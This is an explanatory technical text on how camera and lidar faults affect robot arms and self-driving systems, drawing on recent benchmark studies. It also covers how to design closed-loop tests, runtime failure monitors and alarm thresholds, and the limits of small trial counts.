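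Repeated correction can also hide the original fault. If software adjusts a healthy lidar to match a camera that has moved, the two sensors agree again, so a detector that compares them finds no fault, even though both are now misaligned with the car. If the software also starts each search from the last saved result, the stored calibration can move further from the truth each time. The Kalman filter that followed a drifting sensor had the same weakness.

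The evidence against automatic correction comes only from artificial drift, one camera position and fairly simple software. When Ma and Yan replaced the hand-written edge detector with a learned one and used 20 frames, severe angle errors shrank by 5.2° on nine drives, while mild ones hardly changed. Position errors under mild drift still grew by 33 cm.

A designer can easily test any corrector by running it on drives where the calibration is known to be right, since every change it makes there is an error. Angle and position need separate scores, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In the audit's design, the software returns to the stored calibration whenever it rejects a correction, and it keeps an accepted correction fixed for a whole stretch of driving so that individual bad frames cannot keep changing the settings. Instead of correcting the calibration after a detector's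 alarm, the car can rely less on the suspect sensor until a technician measures its position against a known target.

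## Testing robots and vehicles with camera faults

A camera can also fail outright, so that its image turns black or freezes. Tests on stored images can show how a model labels such an image but not what the machine does next, because a robot that moves on bad data changes what its cameras then record. In a closed-loop test, which includes that feedback, engineers run the robot or car in simulation or in the real world, corrupt one of its sensor feeds and record what happens.

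A robot model's score with healthy cameras is a poor guide to how well it will do when conditions change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six robot models on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and their average success rates were all between 96.5% and 98.1%. When the researchers changed the camera position, lighting, image noise, layout and similar conditions, the averages spread over nearly 15 percentage points. π0.5 had the lowest average of the six under normal conditions and the highest under altered ones.

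### Designing the test

A tester has to settle six things before the first run:

1. **Which camera fails.** Many robot arms have a scene camera, which views the workspace from outside, and a wrist camera next to the gripper. Models rarely depend on both equally, so each needs its own test.
2. **Which fault it has.** A black image contains no information, while a frozen or late one contains information that used to be true.
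3. **When the fault starts.** A fault at the start tests whether the robot can find and grasp an object. A fault after the gripper has closed tests whether it can hold on and finish.
4. **What other sensing remains.** This includes the other cameras and the arm's own position readings.
5. **Whether the task is still possible.** If another controller can do the task with the remaining data, the model is at fault when it fails. If none can, the robot should stop safely, and its success rate says little about how well it responded.
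6. **Which harms to count.** An arm that stops and an arm that sweeps everything off the table both score zero for success. Testers therefore also need to record contact, force, joint speed and dropped objects.

Each faulty run also needs a matching run with healthy cameras and the same starting positions.

### A black wrist camera and a frozen one

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, in the LIBERO simulator. They either blacked out one camera's image or froze it on the last frame before the fault, and left the other camera working. With a fault from the start, π0.5's success rate fell from 93% to between 4% and 29%, depending on the camera and fault, and GR00T's fell from 99% to between 0% and 52%. For both models and both cameras, freezing the image reduced success more than blacking it out.

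The researchers measured physical harm on one group of tasks, with 150 episodes per condition. The table shows π0.5 with faults from the start.

| Camera fault | Success | Sustained high force | Other objects displaced | A joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0% | 36.0% | 42.7% | 38.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
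| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 85.3% |

Sustained high force means more than 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least a quarter of a second. The simulator recorded the largest contact force on the robot but not what the robot was touching, so in some of these cases, one part of the arm may have been pressing against another.

A frozen wrist camera is somewhat worse than a black one by success rate and much worse by force. Failed episodes run longer, which leaves more time for harm, but this explains little of the difference in force because 79% of the episodes with a black wrist camera also failed.

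A frozen image is probably worse because it looks valid. Suppose it shows the gripper 10 cm above a bowl. The model commands a downward movement and the gripper descends, but the image still shows a 10 cm gap, so the model repeats the command. Enough repetitions push the arm into the table or to the end of its reach.

The timing of the commands fits this explanation, although Suh and colleagues did not test it directly. They compared the direction of each commanded movement with that in a matching run with healthy cameras, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. After π0.5's wrist camera froze, the typical value was 1.00 in the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds, so a check made just after the fault would have missed most of the problem. With a black wrist camera, the value in the later period was still 0.74. Commands were on average about equally large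 with a black or a frozen wrist camera, so the black image did not protect the surroundings simply by making the arm move less.

Blackout was worse than a frozen image in one respect, dropped objects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped its object in 6 of 150 episodes with a black image and 3 of 150 with a frozen one. GR00T dropped 10 and 6. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but the gap was larger in versions of the models trained without the arm's position readings. In those versions, π0.5 dropped 43 objects with a black image and 10 with a frozen one, and GR00T dropped 64 and 10. Blackout made the models switch more often between opening and closing the gripper. An image that froze after the grasp keeps showing a closed gripper, which may help the model hold on.

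A fault's start time affected the results as much as its type. When π0.5's wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, the model still succeeded in 69.3% of episodes and exerted sustained high force in only 2.0%. Testing only late faults would have made a frozen wrist camera look like a mild problem. A frozen scene camera was a serious problem even when it froze late, with the model succeeding in 6.7% of episodes.

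Some of these failures were avoidable with the remaining data. After training that included black scene images, π0.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time when the scene camera's image was black, so the wrist camera and position readings contain enough information for those tasks. The scene camera compensates less well for faults in the wrist camera. When the researchers hid only the objects from the wrist view, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for GR00T, even though the scene camera still showed everything.

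Suh and colleagues then repeated the test on a real WidowX arm that used π0.5 to put a block into a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded ten times with healthy cameras, nine times when the scene camera's image was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. A version without position readings failed every trial with a scene-camera fault. The real trials confirm that the wrist camera matters most. They give less support to the finding that frozen images cause more extreme movements, because the real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when an image froze.

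### Repairs that raised success and contact together

Suh and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they blacked out one camera's image in 20% of the training samples. This also helped with frozen images, raising π0.5's success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera. In a version without position readings, training on black wrist images cut the share of time steps with excessive joint speed from 2.93% to 0.39% when the wrist camera froze, but raised the share with contact between the robot and other objects from 5.9% to 10.0%.

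The second repair, which needs no retraining, replaces the failed camera's internal signal with the average signal from normal images. With a black scene camera, this raised π0.5's success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but also raised the share of episodes in which it displaced other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had suppressed movement and that the model then treated the average signal as a valid view. The repaired robot disturbed fewer objects per completed task than the unrepaired one, but many more overall than a robot that stops when a camera goes black, so whether the trade is acceptable depends on the alternative.

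With frozen images, the same replacement reduced contact, object displacement and excessive speed in π0.5, whichever camera had failed. However, a monitor has to detect that the image is frozen before the software can replace the signal.

A fix for one fault may not help with another. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that paints over distracting parts of a robot's camera image. The method raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points when the image had dead pixels, by 4.0 points on average across all the visual faults, and not at all for faults outside the images. They also found that noise in the movement commands, at 5% of the maximum command, made the tested model fail completely, a weakness that camera tests can miss.

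### Missing, contradictory and late views

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests six models on a wider range of visual faults, over about 196,000 simulated episodes. Three are vision-language-action models, and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

| Condition | Success, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5% to 98.8% |
| One camera view missing | 10.1% to 29.3% |
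| One camera late, frozen or replaying old images | 16.6% to 34.5% |
| Two cameras contradicting each other | 51.5% to 70.1% |
| Target object partly or fully masked | 81.0% to 93.4% |

The researchers created contradictions by altering one view and leaving the other unchanged. π0.5 succeeded 79.2% of the time when the views showed different numbers of objects, but 52.5% when they showed the target in different positions. Success doesn't prove that a model resolved the conflict, because two views that show different numbers of objects may still show the target in the same place.

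The models seem to have partly memorised where the target usually is, so the high success rates in the last row of the table may not show robustness. In another condition, both cameras worked normally, but the researchers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place. π0.5's success rate was 22%, compared with 93% when the target was masked, and OpenVLA-OFT's was 4%, compared with 91%. The robots often reached for whatever was in the usual place. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore treats high success with masked objects as a reason for further tests, not as a good result in itself.

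The same study included 200 runs on a real Franka arm, with two models, two tasks and ten runs per condition. When the scene camera's image was black, no combination of model and task succeeded more than once in ten runs. Delaying the scene camera's images by one planning cycle cut π0.5's successes from ten to two when it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but it still succeeded all ten times when it only had to move an object. A delayed image has more chances to cause an error in a long task with several stages.

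On the WidowX arm, by contrast, π0.5 succeeded nine times out of ten when the scene camera's image was black. The robots, tasks and training data differed, and π0.5 may also have used position readings differently, since the WidowX arm failed every time without them. A result for π0.5 on one robot is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

### Driving scores that do not move in the dark

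In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared seven driving systems on 5,689 recorded frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They added darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain or motion blur to the frames at three severity levels, and each system predicted the car's path for the next few seconds. They measured the collision rate, which is the share of predictions in which the car would have hit something. The test was open-loop, meaning that a system's predictions didn't affect the next frame.

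| System | Collision rate, normal | Dark | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 1.18% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.16% |

The benchmark's main safety score divides the collision rate on degraded data by the rate on normal data, with a penalty for invalid outputs, so lower is better. In darkness, UniAD scores 269% and OpenEMMA 96%. OpenEMMA therefore appears far more robust, even though UniAD's collision rate in the dark is lower than OpenEMMA's in normal conditions. Testers should report the absolute rates alongside any such ratio.

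Liao and colleagues attribute OpenEMMA's steady score to its high collision rate on normal images. The system may also make little use of the camera. It receives five seconds of the car's past speeds and curvature along with a single front image, and a car that has been going straight at 50 km/h will usually continue to do so. The average error of its predicted path rose in the dark from 0.95 to 1.09 metres, so the image had some influence, but the study did not remove the speed history to measure how much. GPT-4o may also have made little use of images in DriveBench, where its answers about traffic were about as accurate with black images as with clean ones.

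Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, removed one input at a time from Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path, and measured how far the planned path shifted. In 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the speed history shifted the plan along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was similar in 120 more ordinary clips. The cameras had more influence on steering.

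A test that blacked out this model's cameras and measured only its speed would show little change. To check whether this meant the model was robust, Cercola and colleagues built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. With working cameras, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish the scenes almost perfectly using the model's internal visual signals. The information was present in the model but had too little influence on its choice of speed.

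The failure persisted in closed-loop simulation, where the model could react as it approached the obstacle. In 24 scenes, the vehicle ahead had stopped and the car had to brake. The model drove about 2 metres per second slower than in matching runs where the vehicle ahead did not stop, but still hit it in 13 scenes. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position while the model was generating its path, there were no collisions, so the model was capable of planning a stop.

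Ordinary recordings can hide this weakness. Cercola and colleagues also examined 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, mostly a car parked at the kerb, and only 2.5% of the planned paths crossed it. None of these moments required braking, because human drivers seldom let such situations arise. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* that a driving model's dependence on its camera looked different on recorded drives than in interactive simulation. They also corrected the simulation's scoring, under which a car could leave the road and still earn points.

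When a driving model scores as well in the dark as in daylight, the tester still has to check that it responds to hazards in daylight. If it brakes for an obstacle in both conditions, it is robust to darkness. If adding the obstacle hardly changes its plan even in daylight, the unchanged score only shows that the model makes little use of the camera.

### From recordings to a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how well results on recordings predict what happens on the road. They ran two driving systems in a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

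The researchers applied 72 artificial camera and lidar faults to recordings, then ran the fault software on the car's computers, and then fed corrupted data to the systems while the car drove at 20 km/h. They left out any fault that took longer than 33 milliseconds per camera frame or 200 milliseconds per lidar scan to generate, because the delay would have been a second fault. One detailed snow simulation took about 36 seconds per scan, so they wrote a simpler version. On the road, they began at the highest severity and lowered it after each failure.

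| Fault | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on camera image | Average squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest level |
| Heavy image compression | Average squared steering error of 0.35 | Steered too sharply at the three highest levels |
| Random thinning of lidar points | 74% of normal detections remained | Completed the route at the highest level |
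| Impulse noise in lidar points | 96% of normal detections remained | Failed at all three levels |

Across all the camera faults, steering error on recordings had a correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But none of the five worst combinations of camera fault and level on recordings were among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40.

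Feedback probably explains much of the mismatch. A small steering error in one frame is harmless, but if it recurs in the same direction, the car drifts towards the parked cars. In the lidar tests, some vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections. These gaps barely change an average over the whole drive, but a planner may steer into the space where an undetected vehicle is.

The car held a fixed speed throughout, so the experiment shows which faults the two systems can tolerate but not whether either would have slowed down.

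Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the steering network on artificially degraded images and compared it with the original in real driving. Each network drove three runs in each of four conditions: mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs. The original completed only one, and all three of its runs in sun glare ended in a collision. This suggests that training on crude artificial faults can prepare a network for real ones, but the researchers tested on only one street, which they had also used for training, and the network only steers.

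### Why caution needs a control scene

A system that stops whenever it is uncertain will score well on a test that counts only collisions. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and paired each with a control scene that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. In 163 simulated pairs, a planner called LAW never hit a pedestrian. It also never got past the point where the pedestrian crossed, because it covered only 4.0% of the expected distance. It covered 4.1% in the control scenes, so it barely moved whether or not a pedestrian was there.

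After further training, LAW hit the pedestrian more often, in 1.8% of the scenes, so it did worse if judged by collisions alone. It passed safely in 42.3% of the scenes and covered 96.2% of the distance in the control scenes.

Leaving control scenes out of the training data can produce the same fault. Luo and colleagues trained another model, ReCogDrive, with and without them. Without them, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4% because it braked everywhere, but its progress on the clear road fell from 66.9% to 22.4%. The share of cases in which it braked harder because a pedestrian had appeared also fell, from 16.5% to 3.5%.

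These experiments used healthy sensors. A test with camera faults needs both kinds of scene, each with and without the fault:

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera healthy** | The car should brake or steer clear | The car should drive normally |
| **Camera faulty** | The car should avoid the hazard, using other sensors or a lower speed | The car may slow down, and the lost progress is the price of caution |

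A car whose only sensor is a blacked-out camera can't distinguish the two scenes in the bottom row, so slowing down in both is correct. The top right shows whether a model is indiscriminately cautious, as LAW was when it hardly moved there. The top left shows whether a model makes too little use of what its cameras record, as Alpamayo-1.5 did. If the car behaves the same with the fault (bottom row) as without it (top row), that is acceptable only if another sensor has replaced the missing information.

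### What a few trials can show

Real robots and cars are slow to test, so many of these results rest on ten runs or fewer. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n.

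| Runs without a failure | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The WidowX arm's ten successes with healthy cameras are compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. The retrained steering network's 12 completed runs put an upper limit of 22% on its failure rate, even with mud, rain, glare and a wet road counted as one condition. On the Passat, most combinations of fault and level had only one run, and a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. The limit also applies only to the event that the tester counted. LAW had no collisions in 163 scenes, which gives a limit of 1.8% on its collision rate, but the car hardly moved, and the limit doesn't cover that failure to make progress.

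Small samples can still reveal large differences. The WidowX arm succeeded ten times with healthy cameras and never with a black wrist camera. If the fault had no effect, a gap that wide would occur about once in 90,000 such comparisons. The arm succeeded nine times with a black scene camera and five times with a frozen one, which is much weaker evidence of a difference because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. Luo and colleagues also drove a real car past a pedestrian dummy. It passed safely in one of five runs before further training and in four of five afterward, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time.

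Large simulations can provide less evidence than their number of runs suggests, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent. The 150 episodes per condition in *Blackout vs. Freeze* consist of ten tasks with 15 starting positions each, and a model that fails a task from one position often fails it from the others. When the wrist camera failed after the grasp, GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 26.7% of episodes with a frozen image and in none with a black one. Suh and colleagues allowed for the repeated tasks and put the difference at between 8 and 48 percentage points, a range about as wide as 20 independent runs would give. With 20 runs, zero failures leaves an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, compared with 2% for 150 independent runs.

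Showing that a harm occurs in less than 1% of runs takes about 300 independent runs without it. Trials on the WidowX arm are limited to 133 seconds each, so testing one condition takes up to 11 hours. Combining two cameras, two faults and two start times gives eight conditions, which take up to about 89 hours. A team that doesn't have that much time can use simulation to find the most harmful conditions and run its real trials on those.

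## Setting a monitor that slows, stops or hands over

Replacing a frozen camera's signal reduced the harm a robot arm did, but only once something had detected the freeze. Engineers call such a detector a monitor. It checks a system's inputs or outputs and triggers a safer response when they look unreliable. Its designer has to decide what to measure and how large a reading should trigger the response, and both decisions depend on what the machine will do next.

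### What each kind of monitor misses

| Monitor | What it measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check, before the model | Brightness, sharpness, age of the frame | Black, blurred or late frames | A sharp image from a camera that has moved |
| Confidence threshold, after the model | The model's confidence in its answer | Answers the model has doubts about | Confident mistakes |
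| Detector of unfamiliar input | How far an image is from the training images | Kinds of damage that nobody listed | An old frame that still looks normal |
| Comparison with a predicted observation | The gap between the prediction and the sensor data | Sudden jumps, or a view that stays still while the machine moves | Slow drift |

A quality check finds only the kinds of damage its designer anticipated, even if it is a learned network. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 200,000 images to reject those with random pixel noise, then used it in a driving simulator where three-quarters of the frames were bad. With this classifier, the simulated driver scored 572 points under pixel noise but −578 under glare. With a check based on prediction, it scored 242 under pixel noise and 100 under glare. Scores varied a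 lot between runs, though the gap under glare is large.

A confidence threshold works only if confidence falls when accuracy does, but for the dark food photographs even token probability hardly fell. A detector of unfamiliar input doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it can fail to flag a frozen frame.

A monitor can catch a frozen camera frame by comparing it with a prediction, because the view should change as the machine moves. But real events can also differ from the prediction. If a child unexpectedly runs into the road and the monitor discards the image as faulty, the system loses its warning of the child.

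### FIPER: an alarm that needs two signals

Unfamiliar input alone is a poor reason to stop a robot, because the robot can often cope with it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested one detector of unfamiliar input that flagged 76% of the runs in which the robot succeeded. Their own monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the robot's planned movements are also uncertain.

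FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Both receive the robot model's internal summary of its camera images and position readings. The first has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given input. The second learns to reproduce that output from successful runs only. It does this well in situations similar to those runs and badly in others, so a larger gap between the two outputs indicates a less familiar situation.

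The uncertainty measure relies on the fact that these robot models can produce a different plan each time they receive the same input. FIPER samples a batch of plans, divides the space around the robot into cells, and calculates the entropy of the planned hand positions at each future step:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of plans that put the hand in a given cell. Suppose 16 plans have to get round a cup, and eight go left and eight go right. The entropy is 1 bit. If the 16 plans end up in 16 different cells, it is 4 bits. Ordinary variance can be just as high in the first case as in the second, although a robot with two good routes has no problem. FIPER adds up both measures over recent steps, so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

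Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time limit, but it also flagged 35% of successful runs. An alarm on either signal alone caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

The researchers caused failures by changing the objects and their positions, not by damaging the camera images, so these figures may not carry over to sensor faults. FIPER also raises no alarm when the planned movements agree with one another, however strange the input is, so it can't catch a robot that is confidently wrong. A frozen wrist camera might trigger neither signal, because the old frame looks familiar and every plan may contain the same downward movement. A mismatch between the position readings and the image might reveal the fault, but nobody has tested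 this with FIPER.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Collecting failures is dangerous, so Römer and colleagues set FIPER's thresholds with conformal prediction, a method that needs only successful runs. Suppose engineers record 50 successful runs and note the highest score in each. If conditions stay the same, the highest score of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the 50 recorded scores, the new run exceeds it only by ranking in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

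In general, for M recorded runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

The method doesn't assume that the scores follow any particular distribution, but it does need enough runs. With ten runs, which is how many FIPER had for each of its real tasks, the highest threshold it can set is the highest recorded score, and a new run has up to a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% takes at least 99 runs.

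The guarantee still holds when two signals are required, because both can't exceed their thresholds more often than either one does alone. The table shows the results Römer and colleagues got in practice, averaged over permitted rates from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Conformal, one value for the whole run | 59% | 13% |
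| Both signals are high | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals are high | Set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal is high | Conformal, one value for the whole run | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

FIPER's main result uses a separate threshold for each time step, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Each threshold limits false alarms only at its own step, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of steps in a run. With a 5% chance at each of ten independent steps, about 40% of successful runs would raise at least one alarm.

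The two conformal thresholds also flagged more successful runs than the permitted 1% to 10%. The proof assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but most of the test runs had altered objects or positions, so this result doesn't contradict it. The researchers also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity network and to set the thresholds, which the proof doesn't strictly allow. A network tends to give lower scores to runs it was trained on, and that would make the thresholds too low.

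The assumption about conditions matters most when sensors are degraded. If an engineer records 99 runs in clear weather, the guarantee about false alarms applies in clear weather but not in fog. The method gives no guarantee about missed failures in any weather, because it uses no examples of failure.

### Acting on predictions when the camera fails

Zollicoffer and colleagues' system does more than raise an alarm. It rejects suspect images and carries on using a learned world model. Here, "world model" means a network that predicts what the sensors will record next, rather than the list of surrounding objects that driving software keeps.

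When there are several sensors, the system calculates the surprise of each one, meaning how much its data would change the model's estimate of the situation. It then removes sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the least surprise. For seven sensors, this takes 14 calculations instead of the 128 needed to try every combination. The researchers prepared the model for missing data by hiding random sensors during training.

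In simulated driving, the system usually scored higher than the alternatives as more sensors failed. It handled late, repeated frames worse than glare, and its scores fell steadily as the delay grew. The tests were also easier than real driving, because at least one sensor always worked properly and some of the "sensors" were top-down views drawn by the simulator, which no real car has.

With a single camera, the system encodes each image, rebuilds it and measures the error. If the error is more than five standard deviations from normal, it rejects the image and acts on the model's prediction. It cleans up images with lighter damage. When it accepts an image again, it realigns its estimate with what the camera shows. This version also scored highest in its tests on five kinds of visual damage.

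Despite the method's name, the single-camera check rebuilds an image without using the preceding frames. It therefore detects unfamiliar input but would probably miss a frozen frame. The single-camera tests did not include one.

Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions gradually drift from reality, but they give no time limit, and their results don't establish one. If three-quarters of the frames were bad and these were scattered at random, runs of bad frames would average only four frames, whereas a camera covered in mud would get no good frames at all.

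A designer can work out an upper limit for a car from the last image it could trust:

time before braking = (distance seen to be clear − stopping distance) / speed

Suppose the image showed 100 metres of clear road, and the car's automatic brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the car needs 39 metres to stop, so it can drive on predictions for 3.1 seconds before it has to trigger the brakes. At 31 metres per second it needs 84 metres, so it can drive on predictions for only half a second.

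Even these limits assume that nothing enters the road. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, reaches it in two seconds. On a street with people nearby, the car should start slowing as soon as it loses the image, and use the predictions only to steer while slowing. A robot arm at a table where nothing else moves can rely on predictions for longer.

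Instead of a fixed limit, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLedger*, propose keeping a record. Whenever a robot relies on a prediction, their software stores it, and later checks whether it came true. Before the robot relies on another one, the software looks up how often predictions succeeded in similar conditions, in the same area and over the same length of time. It widens the category until it has at least 25 past cases. The robot should use the prediction only if

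chance that it is right > 1 − (cost of looking again / cost of a wrong prediction)

If a wrong prediction is 20 times as bad as having to take another look, the prediction's chance of being right has to exceed 95% to justify acting on it. A record of 24 correct predictions out of 25 (96%) is just above that threshold, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

In a simulated handling task, robots using this record had a failure rate per prediction 4.8 percentage points lower (uncertainty range 0.8 to 8.7) than robots that refused the same number of predictions at random. The record is less useful once a sensor has failed. A blind robot can't check its predictions, and the software leaves out cases where it can't separate the model's errors from the sensor's. The robot then has to rely on a record from when its camera worked.

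### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of a car's driving minutes involve degraded sensing. A monitor catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Over 10,000 minutes, about 167 hours, there are 100 degraded minutes and 9,900 normal ones:

true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

misses: 100 − 95 = 5

Only 95 of the 293 alarms (32%) are true, because normal minutes are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more alarms than the faults do. The same monitor would have a very different share of true alarms in other climates.

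| Share of minutes degraded | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 5 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 50 | 84% |

A larger share of FIPER's alarms would be false on a robot that rarely fails. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch about 46 of the failures but also flag about 330 successful runs, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

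Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. By the cost rule for acting on an unreliable reading, catching 95 degraded minutes easily justifies 198 needless moments of gentle slowing. Needless stops on a motorway, one every 50 minutes, would be dangerous. Alerts to a driver, like those Tesla's cars display, lose their value if two in three are false and the driver learns to ignore them. If the alarms went to remote operators, a fleet of 1,000 cars would send them 29 a minute. If each took a minute to handle, 29 operators would be busy on average, and far more would be needed when fog covered a whole city.

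With two monitors, the car could slow down when either raises an alarm and stop when both do. If both have the error rates above and err independently, at least one will catch 99.75 of the 100 degraded minutes, with 392 false alarms, and both will catch 90, with four false alarms. Two monitors that watch the same camera won't be fully independent, so the real gain will be smaller.

The calculation also counts every minute equally, whatever the fault. The 95 true alarms might come from two foggy drives, and the five misses might all come from one frozen camera. A monitor that catches 95% of degraded minutes can still miss one kind of fault every time, so its designer needs the catch rate for each kind.

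### A crop check that passed almost everything on

A monitor can also determine how much computing or expert attention a case gets. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) built such a system for crop insurance, using smartphone photographs from small maize farms in Kenya. A farmer can lose the payout if the system misses damage, while a false alarm leads to a review.

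A triage model estimates the chance that a photograph shows damage. If the chance is at least 50%, a diagnosis model classifies the damage as drought or weeds. Otherwise the system records the crop as healthy. The diagnosis model has the same design as the triage model but uses higher-resolution images.

| Images given to the triage model | Sent on for diagnosis | Damaged crops caught | Healthy crops recognised |
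|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Blurred, with altered colours | 91.2% | 98.7% | 29.5% |
| With sensor noise | 96.8% | 99.7% | 11.0% |

Under sensor noise, the system missed almost no damage, but the share of diagnoses that triage avoided fell from 14.4% to 3.2%. In another experiment in the same study, the same noise had a smaller effect, and the system sent 92.6% of cases on for diagnosis.

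Hagbe and colleagues describe this as a safe failure, in which an uncertain triage model passes cases on. But the system doesn't measure uncertainty; it compares the estimated chance of damage with a threshold. Noise made crops look damaged, and it had the same effect on an ordinary single model in the study, which caught more of the damaged crops under noise (97.3% instead of 91.2%) but recognised fewer of the healthy ones. The system's caution was therefore accidental, like that of the indoor robot that stopped under glare. A fault that made crops look healthy, perhaps a green tint, could cause damaged fields to skip the diagnosis model.

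The result was safe for farmers with damaged crops but inaccurate. The diagnosis model can't output "healthy", so every healthy crop that reaches it gets a false label. Even with clean images, this happened to 55% of healthy crops.

Passing a case on helps only if the next stage has better information. In the test in the table, the diagnosis model did, because it received clean images throughout. Hagbe and colleagues assume that a server prepares its images separately, but a noisy phone camera would give both models noisy photographs. When the researchers added sensor noise to both models' images, the F1 score for drought fell from 0.893 to 0.569.

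Hagbe and colleagues suggest, as future work, adjusting the threshold automatically to keep the share of cases sent on constant. That would restore the saving but could also remove the protection, because in noisy conditions the software would have to raise the threshold until it dismissed about one photograph in seven as healthy, using scores distorted by the noise. Hagbe and colleagues also warn that confidence estimates may become unreliable in the conditions where these decisions matter most, and that a threshold chosen on Kenyan photographs needs rechecking for each new region or type of camera.

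### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand is an early example of how a quality check can burden other people. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics who used the system to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

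*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a system that assessed photographs of patients' eyes. Nurses had been sending the photographs to specialists and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The system could answer within ten minutes, but its designers had made it reject images below a certain quality. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

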